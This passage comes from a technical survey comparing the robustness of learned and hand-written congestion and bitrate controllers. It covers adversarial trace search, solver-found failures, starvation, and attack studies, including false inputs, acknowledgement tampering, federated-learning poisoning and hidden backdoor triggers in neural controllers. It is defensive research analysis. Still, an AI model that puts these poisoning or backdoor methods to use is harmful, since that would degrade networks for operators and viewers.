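An operator can reduce δ to zero by defining "achievable" as the best result that Cubic, BBR or NewReno achieved on the trace, which makes the reference exact. This definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to replace one of these three with Sage. But the search error remains, and more computing time reduces it only if the search keeps improving.

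The theorem also treats J as an expected value, but each emulated run gives one noisy measurement. To establish even the lower bound, an engineer should rerun the returned trace several times and average the results, as Ahmed and colleagues do.

### How realistic the conditions are

Hè and colleagues argue that regret stays small if a trace is bad for every controller. This holds for Sage's score, which has a fixed minimum and maximum, but not for Pensieve's, because the penalty for stalls has no limit. In the largest mismatch they report, Pensieve requested 4300 kbps and the reference 300 kbps on a link that delivered 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, the smaller segment takes 20 minutes to arrive and the larger one almost 4 hours and 47 minutes. The difference of 16,000 seconds lowers Pensieve's score by 68,800 points, about as much as the average gap in the table.

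The link is useless with either choice, since nobody would wait 20 minutes for 4 seconds of video, yet the regret is enormous. The limits on the conditions therefore have to exclude such links. With a minimum of 0.2 Mbps, which Mao and colleagues used for their traces, the same wrong choice would add 80 seconds of stalling and a penalty of 344 points. That would still be a serious failure, but it could happen to an actual viewer.

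Pensieve's inputs may explain why it makes such choices. It receives each download time divided by 10 seconds, so a 4-second download gives an input of 0.4 and a 20-minute download gives 120. Its training gave it no reason to learn how to handle values as large as 120. During the periods of scarce bandwidth on one trace, it requested 1200 kbps or more in 10.4% of its decisions, compared with 0.04% for the reference. Because this figure is an average over all scarce periods, it doesn't show whether Pensieve also makes these requests on links that are merely slow, which an operator would need to know.

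AdvNet's limits are tighter, but they apply to each value separately, so latency may jump from 5 to 100 milliseconds and back within a second or so. Few fixed connections do this, although a change of route or a handover between mobile cells can cause a sudden jump. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such traces are worth finding whether or not they occur today, because transport protocols have to work almost everywhere. They recommend using adversarial tests alongside realistic ones.

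Their argument is strongest for programming errors. Developers can fix a coding mistake like the kernel bug without knowing how often it occurs. A learned controller has no faulty line to correct, and Hè and colleagues found that training Sage further on difficult traces made it worse on ordinary ones. The operator therefore needs to know how common the bad conditions are before deciding whether a change is worthwhile. A search for the largest regret doesn't measure this, but the operator could estimate it by checking recorded traffic for similar patterns, such as a sharp drop in bandwidth followed by a recovery.

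The limits also determine which failures a search can find. AdvNet lets two controllers compete for the same link, which allowed it to find runs where one was reduced to sending a single packet at a time. REGUARD gives each controller its own link and leaves fairness to future work, so its traces can't show whether Sage takes capacity from other senders or loses its share to them.

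## Learned and hand-written controllers under the same stress

Hè and colleagues measured 94% less throughput for Sage than for BBR on one trace, but they found that trace by searching for conditions under which Sage does badly. A search aimed at BBR would find other traces on which BBR does badly. Ahmed and colleagues found such traces for most pairs of hand-written controllers in the Linux kernel. A failure counts against learning only if simpler controllers avoid it, so a fair comparison has to put learned and hand-written controllers under the same stress.

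Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (*CCLab*, 2026) tested hand-written controllers under the same stress as Orca and Canopy, a version of Orca trained with a verifier. They conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than hand-written ones.

### An adversary in the loop

CCLab trains a reinforcement learning adversary against each controller, and the adversary acts at regular intervals. In the first set of tests, it falsifies only the controller's estimate of the minimum round-trip time. In the second, it changes only the link's bandwidth, so the controller's measurements are genuine.

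The controllers run as real code in the Mahimahi emulator, on a link with a 10-millisecond delay. The router's buffer holds twice the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data in flight that fills the link without creating a queue. Chen and colleagues average the results over three runs.

At first they rewarded the adversary for lowering the reward that Orca and Canopy use in training. Against Orca and Canopy, the adversary mainly lengthened the queue. Against BBR and Vegas, it lowered both the use of the link and the queueing delay. Any sender that transmits less also has a shorter queue, so this could have been a different trade-off instead of a worse result. In the final version, the adversary's reward is

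−utilisation − penalty

where the penalty applies whenever the recent queueing delay is below the controller's normal average. The adversary therefore has to keep the delay at its usual level and reduce utilisation from there. This mostly worked, although Vegas's average delay still fell slightly in the strongest noise test, from 2.9 to 2.7 milliseconds.

### Noise on the minimum round-trip time

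Orca, Canopy, BBR and Vegas all use the minimum round-trip time, so Chen and colleagues could disturb the same measurement in each. They trained the adversary on 4 synthetic bandwidth traces and tested it on 14 others. They also ran the test on 3 traces from mobile networks. The table shows the share of the link's capacity that each controller used, in percent:

| Controller | Synthetic, no noise | Synthetic, ±5% | Synthetic, ±50% | Mobile, no noise | Mobile, ±50% |
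|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Orca | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| BBR | 81.5 | 76.9 | 66.8 | 90.1 | 83.1 |
| Vegas | 70.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 80.0 | 68.5 |

With up to 50% noise on the synthetic traces, Canopy lost about 3 percentage points and Orca 8, while BBR lost 15 and Vegas 10 to 11.

BBR loses throughput because of how it sets its window. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo et al., 2021) describes the rule: the window is twice BBR's estimate of the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which it calculates from the minimum round-trip time. If that time is 50% too low, the window shrinks to one BDP, and any further delay leaves the link partly idle. Orca probably depends less on this measurement because it starts from Cubic's window, which depends on packet loss, not delay.

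Canopy's small loss may be due to its longer queue. Its average queueing delay without noise was 19 milliseconds, compared with 4 for Orca, 6 for BBR and 3 for Vegas. A queue keeps the link busy when a sender briefly transmits too little, so Canopy can make larger mistakes before any capacity goes unused. However, the longer queue adds delay to every packet.

In CCLab's test, noise of up to 5% lowered Orca's link utilization by less than 1 point, whereas Yang and colleagues found that noise of the same size lowered it by up to 18%. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues added noise to the measured queueing delay, not the minimum round-trip time as in CCLab's test. Their 18% is also a worst case, which CCLab's average over 14 traces can hide. The noise in CCLab's test also raised Orca's 95th-percentile queueing delay from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds, a larger increase than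 for any of the other three controllers.

Orca's result without noise is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that the same Orca model used 81.4% of capacity on the synthetic traces in one noise-free test and 94.1% in a later one. Including the four traces reserved for training the adversary would not account for the increase, because even if Orca had used 100% of capacity on those, the average over all 18 would be only 85.5%. The unexplained difference is larger than the 8 points that Orca lost to noise.

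### Adversarial bandwidth

In the second set of tests, the adversary could set the bandwidth anywhere between 1 and 96 Mbps. Without further limits, it jumped between the two extremes from one step to the next, which would defeat any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps, which is still about half the range, so the traces remained rough. As a baseline, they generated ten random traces under the same limits.

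The test covered Orca, Canopy and four hand-written controllers: Cubic, Vegas, Illinois (which reacts to both loss and delay) and LP (for low-priority background transfers). Each controller ran on all six of the worst traces that the adversary had found, one per controller. Compared with the random traces, utilisation fell by at most 7 points for Canopy, 12 for Orca, 17 for Vegas, 18 for Illinois, 19 for Cubic and 30 for LP.

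On the trace made for LP, bandwidth repeatedly climbs to a peak and declines. LP responds slowly to each decline, so some packets stay in the queue, and the queue grows from cycle to cycle. Once the delay passes a threshold, LP cuts its window sharply, although it has lost no packets and bandwidth may be rising again. The window then grows back so slowly that LP cuts it again before it has caught up. LP used 75% of this link and Orca used 93%. But LP's designers wanted it to yield at the first sign of a queue, so its 30-point fall is weak evidence about general-purpose controllers.

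Chen and colleagues found that Orca and Canopy adjust their windows less smoothly than the hand-written controllers do. On a logarithmic scale, which compares relative changes, their windows moved by 7.1 and 7.3, compared with 2.2 to 4.5 for the hand-written controllers. This contradicted the researchers' initial suspicion that learned controllers do better because they adjust more smoothly. They conclude that Orca and Canopy are more robust because they respond faster when bandwidth changes, while fixed rules limit the others.

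This is plausible, but the measure captures the size of the changes, not their timing. LP's window moved about twice as much as Cubic's on the same trace, yet LP's utilisation fell by 30 points and Cubic's by 18. The only evidence on timing comes from plots for Orca and Cubic on one trace, where Orca's window rises and falls with the bandwidth and Cubic's follows it only loosely.

### Falls from a baseline and gaps to the best alternative

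CCLab measures how far a controller falls from its own baseline, while Hè and colleagues measure regret, the gap to the best alternative on the same trace. The two measures can rank controllers in opposite orders. Suppose a learned controller uses 80% of the link on ordinary traces and 75% on a difficult one, while a hand-written controller uses 98% and 85%. The learned controller is more robust by the first measure because it falls by 5 points rather than 13. But it has 10 points of regret on the difficult trace, and an operator would get higher link use from the hand-written controller on both kinds of trace.

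Similarly, in CCLab's own tests, adding 50% noise to the mobile traces reduced Orca's capacity use by 4 percentage points and BBR's by 7, but BBR still used more of the capacity (83%, compared with 79% for Orca) at almost the same delay.

Chen and colleagues list the utilisation of every controller on every adversarial trace, so both measures can be calculated from their data. All figures in this table are percentage points, except for the baseline in percent:

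| Controller | Baseline on random traces | Fall on the trace made for it | Largest fall on any of the six | Largest gap to the best controller on the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 15.1 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 7.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| LP | 85.6 | 10.2 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 42.5 |

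Canopy does best on all three measures of damage, but Orca's advantage depends on the measure. Orca and Illinois are practically equal when judged by the largest gap, and Cubic lost less than Orca on the traces made for them. The last column ignores delay, so it is unfair to Vegas, which gives up throughput to keep its queue short.

None of these performance drops is a true worst case. Orca, Illinois, Cubic and LP each lost more performance on a trace made for another controller than on the one made for it, so the adversary had missed worse conditions.

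The comparison between Orca and Cubic is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the neural network. On the trace made for Orca, Cubic alone used 95.4% of the link and Orca used 85.5%. Cubic's queueing delay was also shorter, at 51 milliseconds compared with Orca's 62. Because a simpler controller avoids this failure, the failure counts against learning. On the trace made for Vegas, however, Orca used 90.9% of the link and Cubic used 75.7%. Across the six traces, the network raised utilisation above Cubic's on four and lowered it on two.

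### What the comparison leaves out

CCLab does not test Sage or Aurora. Orca and Canopy only correct Cubic's window, so CCLab's results may not apply to controllers that make the whole decision themselves.

The conditions also differ, since the trace on which Sage fell so far behind BBR had occasional packet losses, while CCLab's adversary changed only the bandwidth. CCLab included BBR in the noise tests but not in the bandwidth tests, so it doesn't show how Orca and Canopy compare with BBR on adversarial traces.

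Chen and colleagues summarise two earlier benchmark studies that are less favourable to learning. Giacomoni and Parisis (2024) found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning quickly use available bandwidth but often share it unfairly, and that they perform worse when conditions change. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) compared learned and hand-written controllers and found that learned ones can be unstable and generalise poorly beyond their training conditions. Chen and colleagues object that both studies used fixed scenarios, which may miss the worst conditions for either kind of controller.

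This objection doesn't affect the finding on fairness. CCLab's adversary attacks utilisation, and Chen and colleagues leave attacks on fairness to future work, so a controller that took bandwidth from other flows could still score well. The findings on changing conditions are harder to reconcile with CCLab, because Chen and colleagues say learned controllers adapt quickly to such changes. The choice of controllers could explain the disagreement, since Canopy's training included robustness requirements.

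### What a solver found in hand-written controllers

Arun, Arashloo and colleagues used a solver to search for failures in hand-written controllers. Their tool, CCAC, models a network path as a queue and a link with a fixed average rate, plus delays that can hold packets back in any pattern, up to a set time. These delays cover Wi-Fi links that release acknowledgements in bursts and operating systems that are briefly busy with other work. An engineer writes the controller as logical formulas and asks, for example, whether utilisation can stay below 10%. Each query covers only a limited number of steps, as in whiRL's bounded checks.

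One target was AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease), the classic rule that adds a fixed amount to the window each round trip and halves it after a loss. The solver found a trace on which AIMD uses only half of the link's capacity, although the buffer holds 2 BDP, as in CCLab.

The path first doubles the round-trip time, so the window can grow to 4 BDP before the buffer overflows. One packet is then lost, and the sender halves its window to 2 BDP. It sends nothing while the path delivers 2 of the 4 BDP in flight. The path pauses, drops 1 BDP and delivers the last BDP in a burst. The sender counts these losses as part of the first one, so it doesn't halve its window again. Since nothing is left in flight, it sends 2 BDP at once, and this burst overflows the buffer. The sender then halves its window to 1 BDP, which fills only half of a path whose round-trip time has doubled. The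 path can repeat this sequence.

BBR can do much worse, with arbitrarily low utilisation. It regularly sends faster for one round trip to test whether more bandwidth is available. In the solver's counterexamples, the path delivers the extra packets no faster than before, so BBR keeps its low estimate. When Arun and colleagues doubled BBR's sending rate in the model, the solver no longer found cases of steady underuse with an unlimited buffer. Facebook had independently made the same change to its own version of BBR.

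A proof shows that utilisation under Copa, a controller that aims for short queues, can drop to 50% but no lower if the path has one source of irregular delay. With several such sources in a row, utilisation can drop almost to zero.

These results apply to simplified versions of the algorithms, with one sender at a time, and the solver assigns no probabilities to its traces. The results are worst cases, like the counterexamples for Aurora and Pensieve, so an engineer can't dismiss one set as harmless and treat the other as proof of unreliability.

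### Starvation

Hand-written controllers can fail even more severely with two senders. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) studied "delay-convergent" controllers, which keep delay within a narrow range once they have settled on a steady link. Vegas, BBR and Copa all behave roughly this way.

Very different sending rates correspond to almost the same delay. A controller like Vegas might aim to keep 4 packets of 1,500 bytes in the queue. These take 0.5 milliseconds to send at 96 Mbps and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbps. An error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change the sending rate tenfold, and Wi-Fi alone can add tens of milliseconds of irregular delay.

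Let δ be the widest range over which the controller's delay still varies after it has settled, and D the largest irregular delay on the path. If D is more than 2δ, one of two senders with the same controller can get at least *s* times the throughput of the other, however large *s* is. The theorem requires a deterministic controller that would use at least some fixed fraction of an ideal link's capacity.

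The proof starts with an infinite sequence of link rates, each many times higher than the last. The controller's delays must all fall within a limited range, so at least two very different rates, C₁ and C₂, must lead to nearly the same delay. Arun and colleagues then put two senders on a shared link with rate C₁ + C₂. Irregular delays make one sender measure exactly what it would measure alone on a link with rate C₁, and the other what it would measure alone on a link with rate C₂. Each sender therefore keeps sending at the rate it would use alone.

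They reproduced the effect in Mahimahi on a 120 Mbps link, with two senders in each run:

| Controller | Difference between the two senders | Throughputs (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| BBR | Minimum round-trip times of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 and 107 |
| Copa | One packet arrives 1 ms early for one sender | 8.8 and 95 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender receives acknowledgements only every 60 ms | 9.9 and 99.4 |

Cubic and Reno, which react to packet loss, were also unfair in a similar test on a slower link, but only by factors of about 3. Arun and colleagues argue that this unfairness is limited because the faster sender must eventually lose packets and slow down, which gives the slower one time to catch up.

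The theorem applies to any controller that meets its conditions, including a neural network. PCC Vivace already learns to some extent, as it adjusts its rate by testing small changes during the connection. The random draw in a controller like Aurora may not help, since Arun and colleagues suspect that the theorem also holds for randomised controllers. They leave open whether machine learning could tell irregular delays apart from queueing on real paths. Arun (2022) adds in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* that a controller might avoid the problem by limiting delay without settling into a narrow range.

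### The bar for learned controllers

Cubic and BBR, which are hand-written, also have known failures, so operators who accepted only controllers without them would have to switch off both. *Towards provably performant congestion control* (Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that Cubic reaches only 2% of a link's capacity when the buffer holds 6 packets. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had moved all of its sites to version 3 of BBR by 2025, although researchers still find it unfair to Cubic.

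The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises these algorithms, asks whether a new one could do more harm than those in existing standards. Ware and colleagues quantify this comparison. In one test, a long Cubic download received 53% less data when it competed with short BBR transfers and 26% less when it competed with short Cubic transfers, so only the 27-point difference counts against BBR. The same subtraction works for Orca, a learned controller. On the trace made for Orca, it left 14.5% of the link unused and Cubic left 4.6%, so about 10 points count against Orca's neural network.

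Hand-written controllers have rules short enough for engineers to write as formulas, trace a failure to one rule and prove a limit on the damage, as with Copa's 50% bound. A table of average or worst measured results doesn't show this advantage. Orca's 12-point fall, by contrast, is only the worst that CCLab's adversaries found. An operator might reasonably choose a controller with a proven minimum over one with a better average but an unknown worst case.

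Engineers can get such proofs without writing the rules by hand. Arun's *"Solving" Congestion Control* describes CCmatic, a tool that helps design controllers together with proofs of their performance. It produced the first controller that can limit losses to a constant number of packets per round trip on many real network paths.

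## Deliberate attacks on learned controllers

An attacker who can create the conditions in a trace on which Sage loses 94% of its throughput can cause that failure even if those conditions almost never occur by chance. The damage depends on what the attacker can access. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, distinguish attackers who control a computer, a link or an operator's whole network, and assume that all of them know the system's code and parameters. An attacker on a learned controller could falsify its input values, delay or drop packets on the path, send competing traffic over the same link, or tamper with the training data or the model file.

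The damage from misleading a controller has to be compared with what an attacker could do with the same access by simpler means. An attacker who can drop packets can cut a connection without knowing anything about its controller. Misleading the controller is worth the effort only if a little interference does a lot of damage, or if the victim is unlikely to notice the attack.

### False input values

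*Good Learning, Bad Performance* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on congestion controllers that does not require access to the sender's machine. The controller computes its inputs on that machine, so an attacker who could overwrite them would already control the machine and could simply slow it down. Unlike someone attacking an image classifier, who can look at the image first, an attacker without this access cannot see the controller's inputs. The attack therefore estimates them, computes a harmful change and applies it automatically. It reduced the average throughput of controllers trained by reinforcement learning by about 50%, and increased latency more than 36-fold and packet loss by 45%.

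Sending less shortens the queue, so excess caution alone doesn't produce this combination. Either the victim also overfilled the queue at times, which would harm other senders on the link, or the attack held packets back. The figures don't show how much of the damage is due to the neural network, because the same interference would probably have slowed Cubic too.

*Robustifying Neural Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms Against Noisy and Adversarial Network Conditions* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, reports similar tests of Pensieve in simulation. Changing Pensieve's inputs by at most 5 to 10% increased stalling time by a factor of 5 to 10. One version of the attack used the gradients of Pensieve's neural network, which requires a copy of the network. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial from the results of earlier ones and needs no gradients. This second version caused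 up to 20% more stalling than the first.

Such small errors can plausibly do this much harm, since errors of about 4% of each input's range were enough to change Pensieve's choice in the uncertain situation that Dethise and colleagues examined. The figures are only roughly comparable, because a percentage of an input's range differs from a percentage of its value. A video involves dozens of decisions, and the attacker needs only some of them to be close to a point where the controller's choice would change.

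But few real attackers could change all the inputs. Of the 25 that Zangooei and colleagues list, 16 are the throughputs and download times of the last eight segments. Someone on the network can influence these and, through them, a 17th input, the buffer level. The other eight come from the player and the video. Dethise and colleagues found that larger errors were needed to change the controller's decision when only the 16 network measurements could vary. A real attacker has even less freedom, because a segment's throughput and download time, multiplied together, must equal its size. The thesis therefore probably overestimates what an attacker on the network could do with errors of this size. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their changes to controllers' inputs measure sensitivity and don't model a realistic attacker.

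An attacker can supply false inputs more easily if a system relies on reports from its users. Pytheas, a system for improving video quality, learns from data but isn't a neural network. It makes decisions for whole groups of viewers, such as customers of the same internet provider, based on the quality that their players report. Meier and colleagues did not test an attack on Pytheas, but they argue that someone with enough hijacked computers in a group could lower video quality for the whole group by falsely reporting poor quality. The attacker would need no access to the victims' machines or connections.

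### Packets on the path

The owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot, an internet provider, or an intruder in one of the provider's routers can delay or drop the packets that pass through it. Encryption usually protects the content of a video, but TCP's acknowledgements remain readable and have little protection against forgery. QUIC, a newer protocol, encrypts the acknowledgements too, so an attacker on the path can delay or drop them but not forge them.

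Hand-written controllers are vulnerable to this attacker. Peterson, Jero and colleagues (2020), in *aBBRate*, tested version 1 of BBR in Linux against 30,297 automatically generated attack strategies, which delayed, dropped or forged acknowledgements. Of these, 8,859 misled it:

| Effect on BBR | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Connection stalled | 4,820 |
| Sent more slowly | 4,025 |
| Sent faster | 14 |

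Only attackers who could read and change packets on the path succeeded; those elsewhere, who can only inject forged packets, did not. The counts don't measure how likely an attack is to work, because a program generated the strategies and many are variants of one another. Peterson and colleagues group the successful strategies into five classes.

A slower victim may leave more of the link to the attacker's own traffic. A stalled connection is hard to recognise as an attack because it stays open and data keeps flowing, even though the transfer makes no progress. Only 14 strategies made BBR send faster, but these could affect the most people, since a sender that ignores congestion takes capacity from everyone else on the link.

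Peterson and colleagues also found that BBR resists several older attacks that work on New Reno, such as splitting one acknowledgement into many. A new design can therefore remove old weaknesses while adding new ones, and a learned controller might do the same.

PCC, like its successor PCC Vivace, tests sending rates slightly above and below its current one and compares the results. Meier and colleagues argue that an attacker who drops packets at the right moments can make both rates look equally good, so PCC keeps experimenting and its rate swings by up to 5% in each direction. The swings would hardly harm a single connection, but if 1,000 connections of 10 Mbps each sent to the same destination and swung in step, the destination's incoming traffic would vary between 9.5 and 10.5 Gbps. Meier and colleagues did not measure this attack.

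An attacker on the path could imitate the trace on which Sage fell far behind BBR by dropping a few packets on a fast link. The attack would be worthwhile because so few drops could slow the victim so much, and the victim would have trouble telling them from a poor wireless connection. Random losses also slow Cubic, so this weakness isn't specific to learned controllers.

### A competing sender

Sending traffic over the victim's link requires the least access. A neighbour behind the same congested router or another customer of the same data centre can do it. The attacker can delay the victim's packets in a queue, crowd them out of the buffer and vary the capacity left for them, but can't change the packets themselves.

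The bandwidth tests by Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of what this could achieve, although they changed the link itself and used no competing traffic. Chen and colleagues consider changes to network conditions more realistic than false inputs. On the worst traces, Orca's use of the available capacity fell by 12 percentage points. If an attacker imitated such a trace on a 96 Mbps link by sending bursts that average 48 Mbps, the victim would have an average of 48 Mbps left and would leave about 6 Mbps more of that unused than usual. Most of the harm would therefore come from the attacker's traffic itself, which would affect any controller.

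A more practical aim is to take a larger share of the link. An attacker can keep sending while the victim slows down in response to the queue, which works against any well-behaved controller. It is harder to predict how a learned controller will respond if it was trained without other senders. Mbrice and Liu (2026) note in *Fair-Aurora* that controllers trained alone on a link are not guaranteed to share bandwidth fairly. Such a controller might slow down too readily, or it might not slow down enough and harm other senders even without an attacker. The lack of a fairness guarantee makes an attack plausible, but it does not show how much an attacker could gain.

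### Poisoned training and hidden triggers

An attacker who can influence training doesn't need to interfere with any connection later. *Adversarial Attacks on Federated-Learned Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) studies bitrate controllers trained by federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy on its own data and a server averages the results. One of the 20 participants was malicious and tried to make the shared controller fail for one target viewer while working normally for the others.

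The target was a viewer on a mobile network in the first test, while the others had broadband. In the second test, everyone used mobile networks and the target was travelling by car. The results come from a simulated player that replayed recorded network traces:

| Viewers | Stalling before (s/min) | Stalling after (s/min) | Bitrate before (Mbps) | Bitrate after (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target on a mobile network | 1.27 | 7.81 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
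| Others on broadband | 1.92 | 2.28 | 25.69 | 25.73 |
| Target in a car | 3.08 | 6.34 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| Others on mobile networks | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.34 |

The target's average bitrate barely changed, so the controller must have made its bad choices at moments when they caused stalls, rather than requesting higher quality all the time. A streaming service that monitored only bitrates would not notice the problem. Stalling also rose by 19% for the broadband viewers in the first test.

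The target's ordinary network conditions activate the bad behaviour without any secret signal, so the attack would also affect others with similar conditions, such as other passengers in cars. A competitor could use this to make a streaming service look unreliable on mobile networks.

Zhang and Huang assume that the server can't inspect individual contributions, because a privacy protocol adds them up first. One participant among 20 has little influence on an average, so with their settings the malicious participant has to exaggerate its change to the model about 200-fold, which would be conspicuous if the server could see it. They also assume that the attacker knows the range of the target's bandwidth and how often it changes. Both are easy to estimate for a type of network, but in their experiment the malicious participant also had access to the target's own traces.

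A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that causes harmful actions when a certain trigger appears in its inputs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in controllers for mobile networks. Under the Open RAN approach, which builds such networks from interchangeable parts, operators can buy trained controllers from outside vendors. A malicious vendor could sell a controller with a backdoor that passes every ordinary test. Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors with four known methods, and the trigger lowered the controller's score from about 0.17 to about −4.7.

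Most of this drop is an artefact of the scoring. The controller had only two actions, "maintain quality" and "degrade quality", and each harmful action carried a fixed penalty. At the highest penalty, 0.12 per step, the attacked controller scored −4.91. Over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty alone accounts for 4.7 of those points. Without it, the score was −0.16. The test therefore shows that a trigger can take over a controller's decisions, but it provides very little evidence about the harm to a network. According to Uddin and colleagues, *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on a real Open RAN testbed that such backdoors are feasible.

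Research outside networking suggests that attackers need less access than earlier studies assumed. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026), the attacker supplies a policy that the victim uses in training, and influences the data only through that policy's ordinary behaviour. Corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak success rate above 90% and reduced the victim's reward by 80%. Sage learns from recordings of other algorithms, so someone who contributed recordings might have similar access. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoors that an attacker adds to a component or to a finished model. Someone who can replace a file but had no part in the training could use these.

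A trigger has to reach a network controller's inputs through real traffic. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) says that most backdoor experiments avoid this difficulty by using video games or simplified control tasks, where the attacker fully controls what the victim observes. Triggers made of normal conditions, as in Zhang and Huang's attack, also avoid it. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) focuses on triggers of this type and notes that people download trained networks from the internet every day.

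### What is special about learning

An attacker with a copy of a neural network can compute which input will do the most harm, as the thesis on Pensieve demonstrates in simulation. Without a copy, the attacker may be able to build a substitute. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) did this for a learned decision system by observing its inputs and choices. This would be harder with a congestion controller because its inputs are hidden, although Yang, Cao and colleagues estimated them well enough for their attack.

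A copy of a hand-written controller is just as useful to an attacker as a copy of a learned one. BBR's source code is public, and Peterson and colleagues ran their 30,297 strategies on the real implementation. They also wrote a program that infers BBR's state from its traffic, much as Yang, Cao and colleagues estimate the inputs of a learned controller. An attacker can use gradients only against the neural network, but on Pensieve the search without gradients did more damage, and the main benefit of gradients was that each attack took less computation.

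An input that makes a model fail on one machine could work on every machine that runs the same model. This argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to Cubic, the default congestion controller in Linux. The closest experimental evidence for learned controllers is Zhang and Huang's attack, in which one of 20 participants changed the controller they all used.

The clearest difference is that learned controllers are harder to inspect than hand-written ones. Peterson and colleagues describe BBR using seven states and the conditions for moving between them, so an engineer can trace a successful attack to a specific rule. A malicious programmer could hide a backdoor in hand-written code too, but a reviewer might find it by reading the code, whereas nobody can find one by reading Pensieve's roughly 110,000 parameters.

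Learned controllers are not necessarily easier to mislead than hand-designed ones. Orca handled adversarial noise on the minimum round-trip time better than BBR did, and a single early packet was enough to starve one of two Copa senders.

### How far a robustness proof protects

A robustness proof covers every error up to a size the engineer specifies, including errors chosen by an attacker. Testing cannot give this guarantee. The largest error that Zangooei and colleagues allowed for Pensieve corresponds to 0.1 seconds of download time, so the proof does not cover an attacker who changes a 4-second download time by 5%, or 0.2 seconds.

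The proof must also cover the state the controller is in. If it leaves out the ends of each input's range, an attacker can try to push connections there, even if they rarely go there otherwise. Any counterexample from the solver could give the attacker a starting point, if real packets can produce it.

Small permitted changes can also compound. Suppose a proof guarantees that an attacker's error changes the next sending rate by at most 1%. If the controller computes each rate from the previous one, as Aurora does, an attacker who lowers the rate by 1% at every decision reduces it by 63% after 100 decisions.

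Robustness is the wrong requirement when an attacker actually changes the network. If the attacker delays a video segment, for example, the measured download time is correct, and a good controller should respond to it. The viewer may still suffer, because the player chose the segment's bitrate before the delay began.

A proof about one model file also doesn't apply to a file altered afterwards, so the operator has to verify the exact file that will run. Verification could expose a backdoor triggered by a tiny change in the inputs, because the resulting jump in the output would violate the robustness property. It would probably miss the attack by Zhang and Huang, in which the bad behaviour depends on the difference between mobile and broadband conditions. That difference is far larger than any shift a robustness property covers, and the controller could respond smoothly to small changes within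 each type of network.

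## Repairing controllers by training and by run-time rules

An engineer who knows how a controller fails can train the neural network further, but this may also change decisions that were already right. The engineer can instead leave the network unchanged and add code that overrides its decisions in certain states.

### Retraining on difficult traces

The most direct repair is to train the controller on the traces on which it failed, as Gilad and colleagues proposed in 2019 along with their adversary. Chen and colleagues later tried this on Orca. They started from the trained model, kept its reward and architecture, and added adversarial traces to the ordinary ones. Each time the training program switched to a new trace, it picked an adversarial one with probability *p*.

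With *p* = 0.2, Orca's utilisation on the trace the adversary had made for it rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and its queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Canopy used 86.7% of the same link. But Cubic alone had used 95.4%, so Orca's neural network still lowered utilisation on this trace even after retraining.

Chen and colleagues conclude that retraining doesn't sacrifice performance under normal conditions. Utilisation did stay about the same on ordinary traces, but on the synthetic ones the average queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. They also tried other values of *p*:

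| Share of adversarial traces in training | Utilisation on random traces (%) | Delay on random traces (ms) | Utilisation on the adversarial trace (%) | Delay on the adversarial trace (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 12.7 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 82.3 | 7.7 | 80.1 | 33.5 |
| 20% | 90.8 | 8.7 | 91.7 | 57.8 |
| 50% | 69.6 | 6.6 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| 80% | 33.7 | 3.0 | 90.4 | 39.0 |
| 100% | 34.2 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 18.7 |

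When adversarial traces made up 80% or more of its training traces, Orca left two thirds of the link idle on random traces. Training only on adversarial traces made it much worse even on the adversarial trace. The results rise and fall as the share increases, which suggests that chance in training has a large effect. Chen and colleagues chose 20% after seeing these results, so part of the improvement may be luck. They report utilisation on random traces at this setting as 90.8% in one place and 94.7% in another. Retraining therefore lowered utilisation on these traces by either about 5 percentage points or about 1.

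The paper doesn't report training a new adversary against the retrained Orca. The higher utilisation shows that Orca now handles one known trace, but a new search might find others that are just as bad.

Hè and colleagues had less success with Sage. They retrained it in three ways and measured its gap to the best reference controller, adjusted for the size of the rewards on each trace:

| Version of Sage | Ordinary traces | REGUARD's traces | Random search | Gilad and colleagues' search | Indago | Genet |
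|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.081 | 0.302 |
| Retrained on one kind of trace and tested on that kind | 0.078 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.101 | 0.133 |
| Retrained on all kinds of difficult trace | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.129 |
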